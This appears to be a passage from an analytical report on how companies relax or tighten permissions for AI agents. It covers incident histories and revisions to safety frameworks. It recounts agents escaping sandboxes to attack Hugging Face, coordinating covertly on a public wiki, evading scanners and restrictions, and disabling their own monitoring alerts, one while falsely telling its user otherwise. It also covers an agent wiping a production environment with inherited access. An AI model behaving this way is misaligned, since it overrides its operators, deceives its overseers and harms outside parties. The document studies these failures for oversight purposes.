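Teams then come to depend on the freedom they have given agents. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article for Anthropic, describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving company, who started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three proposed code changes in the morning. He said that only auto mode makes this kind of work possible. A manager at Garner Health said much the same about the company's entire standardized software development process. Auto mode is not blanket permission, since a classifier still checks actions. But if a manager brought back manual approval, overnight work would now stop at the first approval request,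 a drawback that did not exist when the team first decided to use auto mode.

Prompts also fit Rasmussen's account, in which people see the savings every day but not the safety boundary. Companies can measure the savings. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, and Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more code changes. Companies have no comparable measure of the accidents that prompts prevent, because those accidents don't happen.

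Finally, fewer reviews produce less evidence for tightening the rule. Suppose an agent attempts ten harmful commands a month, all of them trigger prompts, and the user refuses 13.6%. The log then records about 1.4 of these refusals a month, and about 8.6 of the harmful commands run. If a broad rule lets nine tenths of the commands through without a prompt, the log records one of these refusals about every seven months, and almost 9.9 harmful commands run each month.

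*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, concludes that "always allow" options reduce fatigue but "silently widen the trusted surface". *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming people's files. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those 105 the user had auto-approved actions. The reports can't show how much auto-approval raises the risk, because they don't count the auto-approved sessions in which nothing went wrong.

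### Forgotten rules in allowlists

A sample report in the documentation for Apache Magpie's audit tool illustrates the permissions such a history can leave in place. It covers a settings file with 215 allow entries, including `uv run *`, which lets the agent run any Python program. The file is an example, not survey data, but it shows why few people would find that entry by reading. The tool's list of dangerous wildcards also includes `bash *`, `npm run *` and `gh api *`.

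The tool compares entries with an exact list, so it misses a rule that has the same effect as a listed one but is worded differently. It also checks how much a rule allows, not whether anyone still needs it, so a narrow permission for a project that ended last year would pass.

Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule allowing some terminal commands, and that this share was growing by about one percentage point a week. It also reports that 5% allowed every command and another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad, such as `python:*`. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether those two percentages are of all users or only of users with a rule. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks.

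The pattern also appears inside OpenAI, where Trębacz and colleagues found that a "sizable minority" of users allowed every command beginning with `python`. One configuration file always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, which would let the agent start another copy of itself without a sandbox or approvals.

Auto mode in Claude Code ignores the broadest of these rules so that its classifier can examine the commands they cover. The rules stay in the settings file, however, and take effect again as soon as the user switches to another mode. If a user spent six months in auto mode and then returned to manual approval for a delicate job, the old `python:*` permission would apply again.

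### Authority that outlives its purpose

In some recorded incidents, an old or borrowed permission contributed to harm. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in two public collections, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database. They selected candidates from 3,754 records by product name, the tag "agentic" and the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. After removing duplicates, they checked each candidate against its news sources and kept 695 incidents in which a deployed agent had failed in its dealings with people.

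Two of the researchers sorted 200 randomly chosen incidents into types of failure and revised the definitions over more than sixteen rounds. They ended with twelve types, and an incident could belong to several. They then coded 139 incidents independently to see whether they agreed. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.74 and 0.93 for the types of failure and 0.95 for the level of autonomy. "Low autonomy" meant that a person was involved in each of the agent's contributions, and "high autonomy" meant that the agent took the lead.

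One of the twelve types is the overextension of delegated authority, in which a permission given for one purpose gradually extends to others. The researchers found it in 16 of the 453 low-autonomy incidents (3.5%) and 28 of the 242 high-autonomy incidents (11.6%), or 44 of 695 overall. The difference fits the idea that agents with more freedom carry old permissions further, but Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from the size of their counts. Journalists choose which failures to report, and because most of the high-autonomy incidents are recent, the effect of autonomy is hard to separate from that of newer products. The search also missed some cases. In a sample of 280 records it had passed over, 23 belonged in the study, which suggests about 230 among all 2,775 such records.

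Microsoft Copilot is an example of access that outlasted its justification. It kept returning content from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had made them private or deleted them, because it used a stored copy that the owners' changes did not affect.

Wang and colleagues list "accumulated uneventful operation" among the things people wrongly treat as safeguards, alongside approval steps, lower autonomy and tests of the model. Their example is a Tesla driver who had used Autopilot regularly for months and posted videos praising it. On his last trip, Autopilot was on for 37 of 41 minutes, and his hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time, despite seven visual and six audible warnings. The car drove under a truck crossing the highway.

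Kiro, Amazon's programming agent, inherited the elevated access that an AWS engineer had for their own role when it received a bug to fix in December 2025. Production changes normally needed two people to sign off, but the engineer's access let Kiro bypass that requirement. Kiro decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working in, which took a service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. This was at least the second such disruption within months, and Amazon tightened its review requirements only afterwards.

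## AI incident records: which warnings changed the rules

Amazon tightened its review rules after an outage that its customers could see. Warnings that cause no visible damage are harder to study because companies seldom publish them. OpenAI did publish some, in its account of how its agents broke into another company, Hugging Face, in July 2026. The account covers the signals staff saw in the six weeks or so before the break-in and what they did about each.

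### Signals before the Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face runs a repository of AI models and datasets. The agents that attacked it were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI runs such tests in isolated computing environments called sandboxes, and switches off some safeguards so that the results reflect a model's full ability. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through a shared internal service. They were supposed to work separately, but they used this service to exchange messages and reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face's systems in search of ways to pass the test.

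According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, identified 1,200 agents that used the message board and 700 that joined the attack. Very hard tasks were one cause. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198.

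The table follows the timeline in OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What they did | What they learned later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board, and internet access that the rules did not allow | OpenAI describes no restriction | Agents had been leaving one another requests since 12 May |
| 27 June | An alert about scanning inside the research network, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents and their message board | Advised that the test did not have to stop | Agents had gained administrator access to the shared service the day before |
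| 5 July | The shared service had crashed, and it contained an unauthorized user and other signs of administrator-level access | Took the service offline, repaired it and restarted the tests on 7 July | Agents reached the internet again on 8 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face's announcement of a break-in | Asked, as a customer, whether it affected OpenAI's data | OpenAI's own agents were responsible |
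| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity by internal accounts | Began stopping the tests within six hours | The activity was connected to the Hugging Face break-in |

### What one team saw in May

The leaders who handled the security response on 5 July did not know that the message board existed, although an internal team had seen an agent use it about six weeks earlier. OpenAI has not named the team or said whom, if anyone, it told. The team may have kept the observation to itself or told someone who did not act on it. Either way, the information did not reach the people who could have restricted the agents.

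The way OpenAI classified such behavior likely explains how a team could see forbidden internet access in May without setting off a security response. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces a statement in which the company said it had treated misalignment, meaning AI behavior that departs from what people intended, largely as a research question. It described such behavior in research publications. A security finding can get a system shut down the same day, while a research finding may only be written up in a paper, with nobody required to act. OpenAI has not confirmed that it handled the May observation as a research finding.

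In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor that had reviewed tens of millions of records of agents doing programming work inside the company. According to AiNews, the review found no scheming or sabotage in real use. But the monitor did not run on the cybersecurity tests. The programming records put no bound on what agents do in a hacking test, just as safe uses of `git log` put none on what they do with other git commands.

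### The alert of 27 June

Missing information is a weaker explanation for letting the test continue after 27 June. By then, the responders had worked out that ExploitGym agents were causing the alert and were using the shared service as a message board and to move through the network. They still advised that the test could go on, and it ran for another week.

OpenAI has not published the on-call staff's reasons. Perhaps the alert looked harmless because agents that scan a network during a hacking exercise can seem to be following instructions. Vaughan found something similar at NASA, where a warning looked weak if special circumstances seemed to explain it. That isn't enough to call the staff's decision normalization of deviance, because a single decision can't establish a pattern. The staff also didn't know about the administrator access, and they may not have heard about the May observation.

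The test continued because nobody had shown that it had to stop, much as Thiokol's engineers had to prove that Challenger's boosters would fail. OpenAI has since reversed this burden of proof for its most serious alerts. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that responders should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If OpenAI had classed the 27 June alert as that serious, this rule would probably have stopped the test, because the responders had already confirmed that the activity was real.

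### Repair and restart

In OpenAI's account, staff first restricted the shared service after heavy use by the agents crashed it on 4 July. Agents had been misusing the service since at least May, but the crash forced staff to inspect it. They took it offline, removed the login details that the agents had shared, blocked the weakness that had given the agents administrator access, and reported that weakness to the software's maker. Rebuilding the service also unintentionally erased the message board.

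The cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again just after midnight (UTC) on 8 July, and by that afternoon they had started a new message board. The staff had fixed the weakness the agents used but had not changed the agents' tendency to look for weaknesses. NASA had likewise repaired the shuttle's tiles without stopping the foam from shedding.

OpenAI had trained the model behind most of the attack during the weeks when the first message board and the internet access existed. When OpenAI later examined one of the training runs, it found that the model had probed its surroundings more and more as training went on, and had sometimes been rewarded for it. Erasing the board therefore did not remove the behavior that training had reinforced.

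The restart happened mainly because the leaders responsible did not know about the message board. OpenAI's incident responders who were on call ten days earlier did know about it, and OpenAI has not explained why this information did not reach the leaders. It also does not describe any check before the restart on whether the agents would try again. Its new procedures specify who may approve restarting a run.

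### The discovery of the break-in

Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI, concerned about its own data, contacted Hugging Face the next day. The 19 July alert came from OpenAI's network, where agents running on another internal model had used material left over from the earlier activity. On 20 July, staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among the files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, which suggested that both companies were investigating the same event.

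This time the staff tightened the rules quickly. They blocked ExploitGym from running and cut most of the research environment's internet access, and by 23 July they had shut down nearly all work with the attacking family of models. By then, agents had run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories.

OpenAI says its current monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. The company already had such monitors but did not run them on these tests. Turning off a model's refusals makes sense in a test of hacking ability, because refusals would hide what the model can do. Monitoring for escapes does not interfere with the measurement in the same way, so the test's purpose does not really justify leaving it unmonitored.

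### A model that OpenAI paused

OpenAI had treated another model more cautiously. In May it announced that this internal model, designed to work alone for very long periods, had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known geometry problem. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes incidents from the start of the model's limited, monitored use. In one case, staff had told it to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the benchmark's instructions were to post them on the public site GitHub. The model spent an hour getting around its restrictions and posted them there. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions and deliberately evaded a scanner that had blocked its first attempt.

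OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from the failures, and trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session and can interrupt it, because a series of acceptable steps can produce a result no user would approve. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the misses to be low severity. It then restored limited access.

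This is much closer to a conservative loop than the 7 July restart was. OpenAI tightened the rules because of what the model had tried to do, and it checked the new safeguards against the same behavior before loosening them.

The evidence for restoring access was weak in places. OpenAI notes that the replays did not always reproduce the original misbehavior, so some of the situations may not have tested the safeguards. One of the low-severity misses was a command to kill every process that the model had permission to kill on its machine, which had no effect because it timed out. The low rating may mean that little of value was running there. But if it reflects the timeout, OpenAI made the same mistake as Dillon and Tinsley's participants, who rated a lucky manager as highly as a successful one.

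### "No serious circumvention" since redeployment

In this account, published on 20 July, OpenAI wrote that it had not observed "any serious circumvention of safeguards" since redeployment began several weeks earlier. It did not report the number of sessions, its definition of "serious", or the share of circumventions the monitor would catch. If there had been 500 sessions, for example, the 95% upper bound on the rate of serious circumvention would be 0.6% of sessions with a perfect monitor and 1.2% with one that detects half. OpenAI was also adjusting the system during this period to interrupt users less. The company says that this did not weaken the safeguards, but the changes make it harder to tell which version of the system the clean record applies to.

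On the same day, OpenAI's investigators found the evidence that linked its agents to Hugging Face. This didn't contradict the statement, which covered one model under its new safeguards. OpenAI (2026) said in its first disclosure of the attack that it had intentionally left those safeguards off in the cybersecurity test. But a reader could easily have taken the 20 July statement as reassurance about OpenAI's long-running agents in general, which would have been a mistake.

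OpenAI has not identified the paused model as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The timing gives some reason to think they were different models. OpenAI had already announced the paused model's mathematical result in May, while the training runs that produced the attacking model began during May and June. OpenAI also describes the attacking model as a prototype that only a few employees used for research. The two could still be related, since both were unusually persistent.

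Some observers saw the pause itself as evidence of normalization. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, praised OpenAI for stopping to build safeguards and for publishing the details, but he also wrote, "We have become numb to all this." In his view, people now expect models to be misaligned and respond only when the misalignment gets in the way of a planned use. The pause fits that description because OpenAI added controls around a model that still sometimes worked against its instructions, though a company that had become entirely numb would not have paused the model.

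### The wiki incident

OpenAI's agents had also been writing to public websites. DseWiki, a German wiki for programmers, had received about 20 edits in ten years when agents began posting there on 24 May. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the agents made about 17,000 posts under more than 3,700 names. They exchanged answers to timed research tasks and advice on getting around their restrictions. A volunteer moderator noticed in June and began deleting the pages, and the agents made backups.

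Visits from OpenAI's San Francisco office network first appear in the wiki's records on 21 June, and the agents stopped editing the next day. This suggests that someone at OpenAI found the activity and stopped it, although the records do not show who it was or what they concluded. If so, at least one employee knew that agents were using a public site as a message board six days before the on-call staff traced a similar board inside the company and let the test continue.

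The public learned of the wiki on 4 September, when a research group called the Nightingale Collective published a report. OpenAI confirmed it the next day, 76 days after the first visit from its network. With the Hugging Face attack, the company had announced the connection one day after finding it. OpenAI explained that it had handled the attack as a security incident but considered the wiki a case of misalignment "similar to the ones we'd shared".

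OpenAI's treatment of the wiki is the clearest example of normalization in this sequence. Earlier cases had made the behavior familiar, so a new case did not seem to need its own announcement, even though it was larger and affected strangers. NASA's staff used the same reasoning when they called foam damage "in-family". The normalization concerned what OpenAI told others. OpenAI seems to have been less tolerant of the activity itself, given how soon the posts stopped.

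Executives may also have deliberately kept the information from spreading. According to Fortune (2026), unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but that doesn't fully address the claim about executives.

Reporting rules might not have changed this. OpenAI has signed the European Union's code of practice for AI, which sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that a wiki full of agents' messages does not clearly fit either category.

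### Clean records at Anthropic, Amazon and a private inbox

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 past runs for unreported incidents and found three runs in which its models had broken into outside systems without anyone noticing. Before the review, the record showed no intrusions in those runs, so the rule of three would have given an upper bound of about one in 47,000. The three intrusions meant the true rate was at least as high as that bound. The bound was unreliable because it depended on someone noticing every intrusion.

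Even that rate could be misleading, because many of the runs probably gave the agent no route to an outside system. If only 1,410 runs had such a route, the rate among runs where an intrusion was possible would be about one in 470. The evidence was already in stored logs, and a company can search old logs whenever it learns of a new kind of failure. OpenAI did the same after the Hugging Face attack, reviewing millions of past runs.

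A disruption of the same kind gave Amazon a warning before Kiro's outage, but the company tightened its review requirements only after the outage.

In the other cases, people failed to tighten the rules in time. The email agent is a rare documented case of someone loosening them because of a good record. Its owner had watched it handle a test inbox properly for weeks and then let it work on real mail, some of which it deleted. It was reasonable to trust the agent with the test inbox, but its record included no work on the real one, so the owner first learned how it behaved there from the deletions. If the agent had only been able to suggest deletions for the first few days, the owner would have learned the same thing without losing any mail.

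### Agents that weakened their own monitors

A permission loop depends on logs and alerts. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases, which OpenAI disclosed in October 2026, of agents interfering with them. On 3 October, an agent working on a repair turned off automatic alerts to the security team. A user had earlier told it not to send messages while it searched the company's chat history, and the agent treated this as a reason to silence the alerts. In the second case, discovered on 6 October, an agent moving a program to a new system removed the monitoring connection so that the program would match a reference version. It then told the user that it had not removed the monitor.

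Both agents had considered whether to keep the monitoring and interpreted an ordinary coding instruction as permission to weaken it. The first case resembles what Wang and colleagues call the overextension of delegated authority, except that the agent was given a restriction, "do not send messages", and treated it as permission to disable a safeguard.

These cases matter for any rule that loosens after a period without alerts, because an agent that can switch off the alerts can produce that period itself, even without meaning to earn more freedom. OpenAI suggests that the behavior may be a "benign" kind of excessive persistence but says it has no satisfying explanation. Whether the agent had a motive makes little difference to its track record, because a disabled alert doesn't record incidents. A company can guard against this by storing alerts and logs where the agent can't access them,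 and by regularly triggering a harmless test alert to confirm that it arrives.

OpenAI published both cases within about two and a half weeks, much sooner than it had acknowledged the wiki. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Admits Its AI Agents Disabled Internal Safety Alerts* (2026), the company was also assessing wider risks and planning stricter safety requirements. This time, the warning led OpenAI to promise changes before anyone outside the company was harmed.

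### How many incidents are on record

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* had collected 44 incidents by June 2026 in which agents clearly acted against their user's intention. METR scores each incident for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task. Twenty-five involve both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user who looked more closely.

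None of the 44 agents had effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every case if someone had applied it. A month later, the unmonitored tests at OpenAI showed why that condition matters. The October cases also weaken the conclusion, because one of those agents turned off alerts.

METR took 18 of the 44 incidents from its own tests, choosing only the most interesting of more than 100 solutions that involved cheating. It found another 24 in public documents, and companies shared the remaining two anonymously. Of the 24 public incidents, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, and three come from an OpenAI blog post. The total therefore doesn't measure how often agents misbehave, and the difference between the two companies' counts may only reflect how much each publishes.

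Counts also depend on what qualifies as one incident. The Hugging Face attack involved 700 agents but would normally count as one incident. Fortune (2026) reported that investigators later linked the wiki incident to agents on 12 more websites, with activity before and after the period in the original report.

Automated collections add their own errors. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization, runs an incident monitor with AI-written summaries, and it has at least three entries for the wiki. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) says the activity began in May 2023. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates it to spring 2024. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) combines it with the Hugging Face attack. A researcher counting entries by year would find three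 incidents in three different years, two of them before the models involved existed.

### Disclosure, denominators and hindsight

AI companies largely decide which incidents the public hears about. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced a framework for reporting misalignment and published its first six reports under it. Forlini (2026) points out in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* that the framework is voluntary, so the company can still withhold cases. OpenAI described its earlier disclosures as "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". METR warns that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies have not reported or not noticed.

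Even the published cases often omit the total number of runs, which is needed to calculate how often a problem occurs. In one of the six reports, a model in training wrote notes telling itself to disregard its normal constraints, and OpenAI counted 27 instances. In another, a model's notes included instructions to conceal mistakes, which happened "many" times. OpenAI's researcher called the 27 instances relatively infrequent, but Forlini's account doesn't give the number of runs. Twenty-seven instances in a thousand runs would be a serious fault and would justify very different permissions from 27 in ten million, which might come from a few odd training tasks.

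Outside investigators could check only part of the Hugging Face story. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, and METR (2026) took no payment for the work. They looked mostly at 7 to 13 July, and their scope excluded the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own investigation. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the dates in scope as 26 June to 13 July and adds that, apart from exceptions it notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. Their report is therefore good evidence about how the agents behaved, but the public has to rely on OpenAI for what staff decided, and especially for what happened to the May observation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has since asked for independent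 researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to the models and their training data.

Hindsight also affects OpenAI's account. The company wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could" have led to an earlier response, but wrote "should" in the summary it published the same day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is accurate about the alert of 27 June, but the responders had to judge that alert without knowing what would follow. The claim that today's monitor would have caught the attack early also relies on hindsight. OpenAI used what it had learned from the attack to improve its monitoring techniques and then applied them to the same attack, so the result is a poor guide to how well the monitor would catch something new.

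OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts its staff received that spring and how many they were right to dismiss, so outsiders can't fairly judge the decision of 27 June. Letting the test continue looks careless if there were only two alerts. The mistake is much easier to understand if there were 500 and 499 came from agents harmlessly scanning their own test machines, but in that case the new 30-minute rule will also stop many harmless tests.

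## Policy histories: how AI developers revise their own safety rules

AI developers also revise their safety frameworks, which apply to all their models. Anthropic has published successive versions of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, since September 2023. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Both frameworks set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model could help cause severe harm. Outsiders can compare the dated versions to see which rules a company loosened and what reason it gave.

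### What changed, and the reasons given

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) ends with a log of every revision, usually with a reason. OpenAI's history is shorter, with one full revision in April 2025 and another under way by August 2026. The table labels each of the main changes "looser" if the company gave up a duty or gained room for exceptions, "tighter" if it did the opposite, and "clearer" if it mainly changed a definition. The last two rows are changes in practice that the companies announced outside their frameworks.

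| Date | Company | Change | Coding | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Doubled the maximum time between full tests, from three months to six | Looser | Feasibility: the shorter interval led to rushed tests |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | A model's ability to copy itself and adapt now leads to more tests, not automatically to stronger safeguards | Looser | New view of the risk |
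| October 2024 | Anthropic | Added a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI research | Tighter | Expected future risk |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | May adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Looser | Competition |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Moved autonomous replication to a research category without set thresholds | Looser | Feasibility: poor understanding and weak tests |
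| April 2025 | OpenAI | Added separate reports on safeguards | Tighter | To check that safeguards work |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Stopped requiring its current security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders | Looser | New view of the risk |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Replaced its commitment to pause without adequate safeguards with company plans and advice to the industry | Looser | Competition |
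| February 2026 | Anthropic | Added a risk report every three to six months | Tighter | Transparency and accountability |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | Narrowed the definition of its threshold for automated AI research | Clearer | Feasibility: hard to define |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Required wider monitoring and stricter isolation in training and tests | Tighter | An incident, and observed behavior in tests |
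| November 2026 | Anthropic | Delayed training and introduced a 14-day wait | Tighter | Precaution, without an incident |

Six of the twelve changes loosened the rules. The companies justified two of these by competition, two by feasibility and two by a new view of the risk, and none by a period without incidents. Only OpenAI's changes of August 2026, which tightened the rules, clearly belong to a permission loop, because they responded to what the company's systems had done.

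A good record may still have mattered, because a company would find it hard to drop a safeguard a month after an accident that the safeguard might have prevented, whatever reason it gave. The table also lists only the reasons the companies chose to publish.

### Missed requirements that became easier ones

The October 2024 revision comes closest to loosening on a record, although the record concerned Anthropic's own compliance and not its models' behavior. After a year under the first policy, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed the rules and found four kinds of lapse:

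- It had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline. The new policy extended the interval to six months.
- In one field, it had not designed its tests to establish a safety margin equal to a sixfold growth in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). The new policy dropped the fixed margin.
- It had replaced some of the tasks named in the policy with others that it considered better. The new policy removed the ambiguity about whether this was allowed.
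- Some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic began to track such gaps.

Anthropic judged that all these lapses posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of compliance. In the first two cases, it missed a requirement, saw no harm and relaxed the requirement, which is the sequence Vaughan described at NASA.

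Anthropic had better reasons than NASA. A thorough test twice a year may find more than a rushed one every quarter, and a fourfold increase in effective compute also triggers a full test, so a rapidly growing model would not go untested for six months. Nobody knew how to follow the fixed-margin rule, because Anthropic's methods did not allow confident predictions of what a larger model would do. But Anthropic still needed a margin after dropping the number, and it wrote that such predictions might become necessary later.

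### Thresholds that came within reach

Anthropic made several revisions as its models approached the level where a rule would apply. On 14 May 2025, it excluded all sophisticated insiders, such as employees with the skill to steal a model, from the threats that its ASL-3 security standard must withstand. (ASL, or AI Safety Level, is Anthropic's name for a set of safeguards.) Eight days later, it put ASL-3 into effect for the first time when it released Claude Opus 4.

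Anthropic argued that the main biological danger at this level came from large numbers of people using a model without effective safeguards, and that a jailbreak was more likely to lead to this than theft by one of a few employees. The argument is plausible, but it would have been equally plausible a year earlier, which suggests that the company examined the requirement closely only once it had to meet it. Anyone preparing to follow a rule might do the same, whether to correct a mistake or to avoid an expense.

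In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research then in force. It also admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, although its policy required one only above the threshold.

Under the July 2026 definition, one way to cross the threshold is for AI to double the pace of progress. Anthropic compares the pace both with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest sustained pace seen before such help. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. If models normally improve by a factor of 9 a year, measured in effective compute, the doubled pace is a factor of

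9 × 9 = 81

Suppose human researchers run short of ideas, so that the yearly factor would fall from 9 to 3 without AI, but AI keeps it at 9. Progress is then twice as fast as it would be without AI, because two years at a factor of 3 give 3 × 3 = 9, but it is no faster than before. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, which is meant to detect runaway acceleration, because the two effects might continue to cancel out.

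The table codes this change as "clearer" because Anthropic says this is what it had always intended. A stricter coder could call it "looser", since AI could account for half of all progress without triggering the safeguards.

### The end of the commitment to pause

Anthropic made the largest revision to its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026. The first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research organization. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without such safeguards.

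Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic no longer promises to follow the industry-wide recommendations on its own. The policy describes a collective action problem, in which each company acts sensibly for itself but the result is bad for everyone. If a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

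This argument depends on a prediction about a situation that Anthropic acknowledges "has not yet arisen" but says it is preparing for. A pause by one leading company might also have effects the argument leaves out, such as making it easier for governments or rivals to slow down. But if Anthropic is right, keeping the old commitment could increase the total risk, so a looser rule isn't necessarily more dangerous.

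Some of the new provisions work against the loosening. Anthropic promises to delay development as needed if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards that it does not yet match. If it relies heavily on the argument that rivals pose the same risks, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to oversee the company, must approve the risk report. Anthropic (2026) says the new measures are meant to increase transparency and accountability. The measures give outsiders more information about the company's decisions but fewer grounds for saying it has broken a promise.

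The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, released in 2025, already allowed the company to adjust its safety rules in response to competitors. This provision drew particular attention at the time, according to AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. OpenAI said it would publicly acknowledge any such adjustment. In AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, found the new structure more sensible and welcomed its attention to misaligned models used inside the company. But he thought the framework committed OpenAI to little, because it did not state how sure the company had to be that a safeguard worked.

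OpenAI's research categories cover risks for which it considered its understanding or its testing methods too weak to set firm thresholds. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists bypassing safety mechanisms and autonomous replication among them. Fifteen months later, OpenAI's agents got around the restrictions on a test and broke into Hugging Face, which shows that a risk can be close even when it is hard to measure.

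### Opening access after little misuse

In 2019, a period with little sign of misuse helped OpenAI justify loosening its limits on the release of GPT-2, a language model that could continue a short opening into a fairly convincing news story. OpenAI feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam, so in February it released only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It released versions with 355 million in May and 774 million in August, then the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

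In *GPT-2: 1.5B Release* (2019), OpenAI wrote that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but acknowledged that it couldn't be aware of all threats. A fake review or news story that fools its readers doesn't produce an incident report, so the detection rate was probably low. OpenAI's observations also covered only models smaller than the one it was deciding whether to release.

OpenAI also had evidence about the larger model itself. In a study by its partners at Cornell University, readers rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than text from the version already public (6.91 out of 10, against 6.72). OpenAI also built a detector that recognized about 95% of the full model's text, though it did not consider this good enough to rely on alone. Withholding the model would also have achieved less by then, because two researchers at Brown University had published their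 own copy in August.

OpenAI could stop after any stage of the release, but it could not recall the models it had already published, because anyone who had downloaded one could keep and share it. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw access later, so it can reasonably act on weaker evidence than one that publishes the model itself.

Anthropic makes a more general promise in its constitution for Claude (2026), which describes the character and conduct it wants from its models and which it uses to train them. The company expects to let AI systems do more kinds of things on their own as its trust in their values and behavior grows. It considers giving them high-stakes power that people could not take back a much larger step that calls for extreme caution.

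Anthropic is describing a permission loop as an aim, and it sensibly distinguishes freedom that people can revoke from power that they can't. It does not give a figure for how much good behavior would be enough. A model told that trust leads to more freedom could also have a reason to behave well while people are watching, which makes its good behavior weaker evidence that it can be trusted. Anthropic asks Claude to behave the same whether or not it is being observed, but it needs an independent way to check whether Claude does.

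### The tightening of 2026

OpenAI changed its practice within weeks of the July attack. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company first stopped its most advanced models from working in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. The company soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided case by case which workloads could resume. On 18 August, many workloads still did not meet the new security requirements. Staff therefore had to show that a workload was safe before restarting it, the reverse of the June decision on the ExploitGym test.

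OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested smaller ones. Its new monitoring begins with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token, the short piece of text the model produces at each step. More powerful automated systems then investigate anything suspicious. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors.

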